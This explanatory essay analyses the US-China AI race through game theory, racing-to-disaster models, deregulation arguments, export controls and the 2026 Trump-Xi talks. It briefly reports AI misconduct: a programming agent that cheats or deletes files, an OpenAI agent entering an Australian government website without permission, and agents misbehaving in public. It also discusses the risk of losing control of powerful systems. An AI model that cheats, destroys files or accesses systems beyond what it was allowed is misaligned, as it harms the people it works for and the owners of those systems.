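Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others do, shows why beliefs about a rival matter so much. Suppose each country can either race or show restraint, for example by delaying powerful models until it has tested them properly. Each cell in the tables below lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second, and the numbers only rank the outcomes.

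In a prisoner's dilemma, the best result for either country is to race while the other holds back.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that China shows restraint. The United States has an expected payoff of 3*p* from restraint and 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* from racing, so racing is better by one point whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint.

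The stag hunt is named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. The table differs from the one above only in the payoff for racing alone, which falls from 4 to 2.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Restraint is still worth 3*p* to the United States, but racing is now worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, so restraint is better if *p* is above one half. Both countries can safely hold back if each is confident enough that the other will.

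In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence is closer to this second kind of game. If superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power, that is a reason to race, but it also makes winning more dangerous, because a rival might go to war to prevent that outcome and the owner might lose control of the system. Someone who expects the winner to keep control and the loser to do nothing will see a prisoner's dilemma instead.

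A government that sees the AI race as a stag hunt may still race if it thinks its rival does not. Suppose American officials believe there is a 60% chance that Beijing wants dominance and will race regardless. Then *p*, the chance that Beijing will hold back, is at most 40%, and they should race too. Seeing this, Chinese officials would have less reason to expect American restraint and might race even if they had not planned to. This is a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions confirm the other's fears.

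One anecdote suggests that this is happening. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was in Shanghai when the White House published *Winning the Race*. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

Fear of losing also means each side must be more confident that its rival will show restraint before doing so itself. If being left behind scores −3 instead of zero, restraint is worth 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3, and it beats racing only if *p* is above 80%. Warnings that a few months' lead could decide everything therefore make cooperation harder, even when both sides would prefer it.

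Both tables treat a country as a single player that chooses once. But American companies also race one another, and an agreement between governments would do little if it did not bind those companies. Governments can also choose repeatedly, punish cheating and limit themselves partially, all of which give cooperation a better chance than the tables imply.

### What a close race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can trade safety for speed. Each team has a random capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

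A team scores 1 for winning safely and 0 for a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* ("enmity") is how much the team minds losing. An *e* of 1 means the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it accepts defeat, it can expect s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

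s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level it can keep without losing the race, which is its lead divided by enmity (Δ / e), up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.4 leaves a 60% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chances fall to 20% and 80%. Disaster is thus more likely when the race is closer or enmity is higher. Adding more teams can also increase the danger.

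Teams that know more about each other's capabilities can face a higher risk of disaster. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, which averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. Teams that learn they are far ahead become more careful, but small leads, which make teams less careful, are more common.

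Applied to the United States and China, the model implies that a shrinking lag makes both sides more reckless, and that measuring the lag precisely could make them more reckless still. The percentages are only illustrations, since nobody knows how to measure enmity or convert a four-month lead to the model's scale.

The result about knowledge also assumes that uninformed teams have sensible expectations, which Americans in the late 1950s did not. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" that supposedly favoured the Soviet Union, but in 1961 satellite photographs helped show that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles that could reach the United States. Better information can calm people who have overestimated a rival's progress.

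The model also has only one race with one winner, while real laboratories release several models a year and can learn from small accidents. In the model, safety always reduces speed, but a programming agent that cheats or deletes files is also a worse product, so companies have some commercial reason to fix it. The model has no government either. If an authority could make both teams meet the same high standard, each would lose the same amount of speed, and the leader would still win. That is a strong argument for rules that bind both countries, but a weaker one for a government regulating only its own companies.

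### China as an argument against regulation

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States often argue that it would let China win. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models. According to Transformer, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it targeted large models regardless of how they were used. The argument about China may therefore not have been decisive.

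In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that without the ban the country would lose the race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, which suggests that this argument does not always prevail, even in Washington.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three assumptions behind it: that giving up safety rules gains a country a lasting lead, that the rules were slowing it down significantly, and that the extra speed makes it safer. The title plays on mutual assured destruction. If every country drops its safeguards to get ahead, none stays ahead for long and all face more dangerous AI.

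On whether a lead can last, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. These percentages probably come from Arena's ratings and so mean little, but better measurements also show a lag of months rather than years. A lead of months can still have value. Anthropic got that value from its Mythos model through restraint, by holding the model back while giving defenders early access.

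Abiri's evidence that good rules impose little burden comes largely from research on environmental regulation, and it may not carry over to AI. But the delay from some rules is easy to overstate. A law requiring a month of testing before every release would delay each American model by a month and cut a four-month lead in public releases to three months. The lead wouldn't keep shrinking, because laboratories could work on their next models during the tests. A rule that stopped research, or took staff away from it, would slow them more.

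Contrary to the argument, China also has rules for AI. Since 2023, it has required companies to register public chatbots and assess their security. Many of these requirements concern political censorship rather than dangerous capabilities, so they are no substitute for safety tests, but they show that Beijing is willing to burden its own companies for the sake of control.

Opposing camps in Washington both invoke the AI race to support their policies. Anthropic wants to win by denying China chips, while Nvidia has argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. David Sacks, when he was President Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Invoking the race can't settle this disagreement, because the two sides define winning differently. Samm Sacks of New America called it an "open secret" in Washington that people can get almost anything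 done by attaching the word China to it.

### Controls and countermeasures

American restrictions on technology and Chinese restrictions on minerals have followed each other closely.

| American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|
| October 2022: controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools | July 2023: export licences for gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use |
| 17 October 2023: tighter chip rules | 20 October 2023: export licences for graphite, used in batteries |
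| 2 December 2024: controls on memory chips, and 140 companies blacklisted | 3 December 2024: ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
| 29 September 2025: blacklist extended to subsidiaries | 9 October 2025: much wider controls on rare earths |
| November 2026: limits on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | November 2026: threat of countermeasures |

The sequence of restrictions fits a security dilemma. Washington restricted chip exports to protect its military advantage, which gave Beijing a reason to show that it could do harm in return. China's restrictions then encouraged Americans to see dependence on China as a danger. But timing alone can't prove that every Chinese step was retaliation, and trade disputes unrelated to AI contributed to some of them.

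The cycle has also stopped, at least for now. In November 2025 both governments suspended their latest measures for a year because each could badly hurt the other's industries. Such truces are fragile. China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire in late November 2026, days after the new American rule on rented chips (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). The wider trade truce was due to expire on 10 January.

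Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told the same outlet that Beijing blamed the latest restrictions on divisions inside the US administration and saw Trump as its best hope of containing them. If she is right, Chinese leaders did not see the new rule as proof that Trump himself wanted a technological war, so they would have found it easier to keep talking.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

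Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. NOTUS reported that after the Beijing summit in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, including who gets to use the technology. They had signed nothing by September (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

Both countries were suspicious of calls to slow AI development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for tighter regulation of frontier AI and for cooperation with China to make it work. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, reports that Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering to help the United States.

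They nevertheless reached a modest agreement at the Washington summit later that month to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments published almost identical sentences, except that the American version used "super intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese version used AI. Trump prefers "super intelligence" for all AI, so the American wording doesn't mean that the two leaders negotiated over superhuman machines. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

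An incident channel between the two governments could be useful. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website without permission. If an American AI agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, Washington would want a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. A channel also helps only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

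Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on minimum safety guardrails for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but neither government explained what those would be. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump told a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety. These positions are compatible if Trump wanted a bilateral deal without an international regulator, but they leave little room for strict limits.

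Bessent alone described the most specific promise afterwards. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his claim that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no written statement from the talks that included this promise. China's account contained only a general wish to keep AI under human control.

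In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed to something narrower, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the agreement. Bessent's version would cover far more, from missile defence to drones, but without a text nobody can say what "involved" means. Even a soldier who approves a list of targets every few seconds, with little control over the decisions, would count as involved.

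As far as the public record shows, the US and Chinese governments made no written agreement in 2026 to limit what AI either could build, require tests before release, or let either inspect the other's laboratories.

### Whether a narrower gap makes agreement easier

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should first build a clear lead and then offer China a deal. He argued that once Beijing knew it could not win, it would accept limits in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the lead became decisive, and that the United States might no longer care about a safety agreement once it had won.

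The nuclear record is mixed on whether rivals must be equally armed before they agree to limits. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspections while the Americans kept their weapons. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles by treaty in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up. Yet in 1963, when the United States still had several times as many warheads, they had agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. Each could detect most of the other's tests from a distance, so the ban didn't depend on trust or on equal arsenals.

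Detection may matter more than the size of the gap in AI too. Suppose the leader is L months ahead, both countries agree to pause, and the follower secretly continues at its usual pace. If the leader takes *d* months to notice, its lead falls to

L − d.

The smaller the leading country's lead, the faster it must be able to detect cheating before it can safely agree to stop AI development. If it discovers cheating after four months, a 12-month lead shrinks to eight months, while a four-month lead disappears. With a lead of a year or more, it could even pause alone for a few months.

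A narrower gap gives the leader more reason to want an agreement, but also makes it more afraid that the other side will cheat. American officials have little reason to accept limits if they think they can win outright. If they expect China to match every advance within months, they have less to gain from rushing and more to fear from what China might build carelessly.

The events of 2026 are too few to settle which effect is stronger. Washington and Beijing agreed on the incident channel two months after Kimi K3 brought China close to parity on one ranking. But they were also extending a trade truce, and several AI agents had recently misbehaved in public. The talks continued in November, after American models had pulled ahead again.

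Some kinds of cooperation don't depend on the gap between American and Chinese AI. No government wants its rival to lose control of a powerful AI system. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American laboratories could publish ways of keeping AI under control for the same reason, as long as these didn't also make Chinese models much more capable.

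Limits on capability are harder to verify because inspectors would have to find hidden training runs. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, such as Huawei's at Horinger, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a dangerous model requires, so an agreement that inspectors could enforce in 2026 might be much harder to enforce a few years later.
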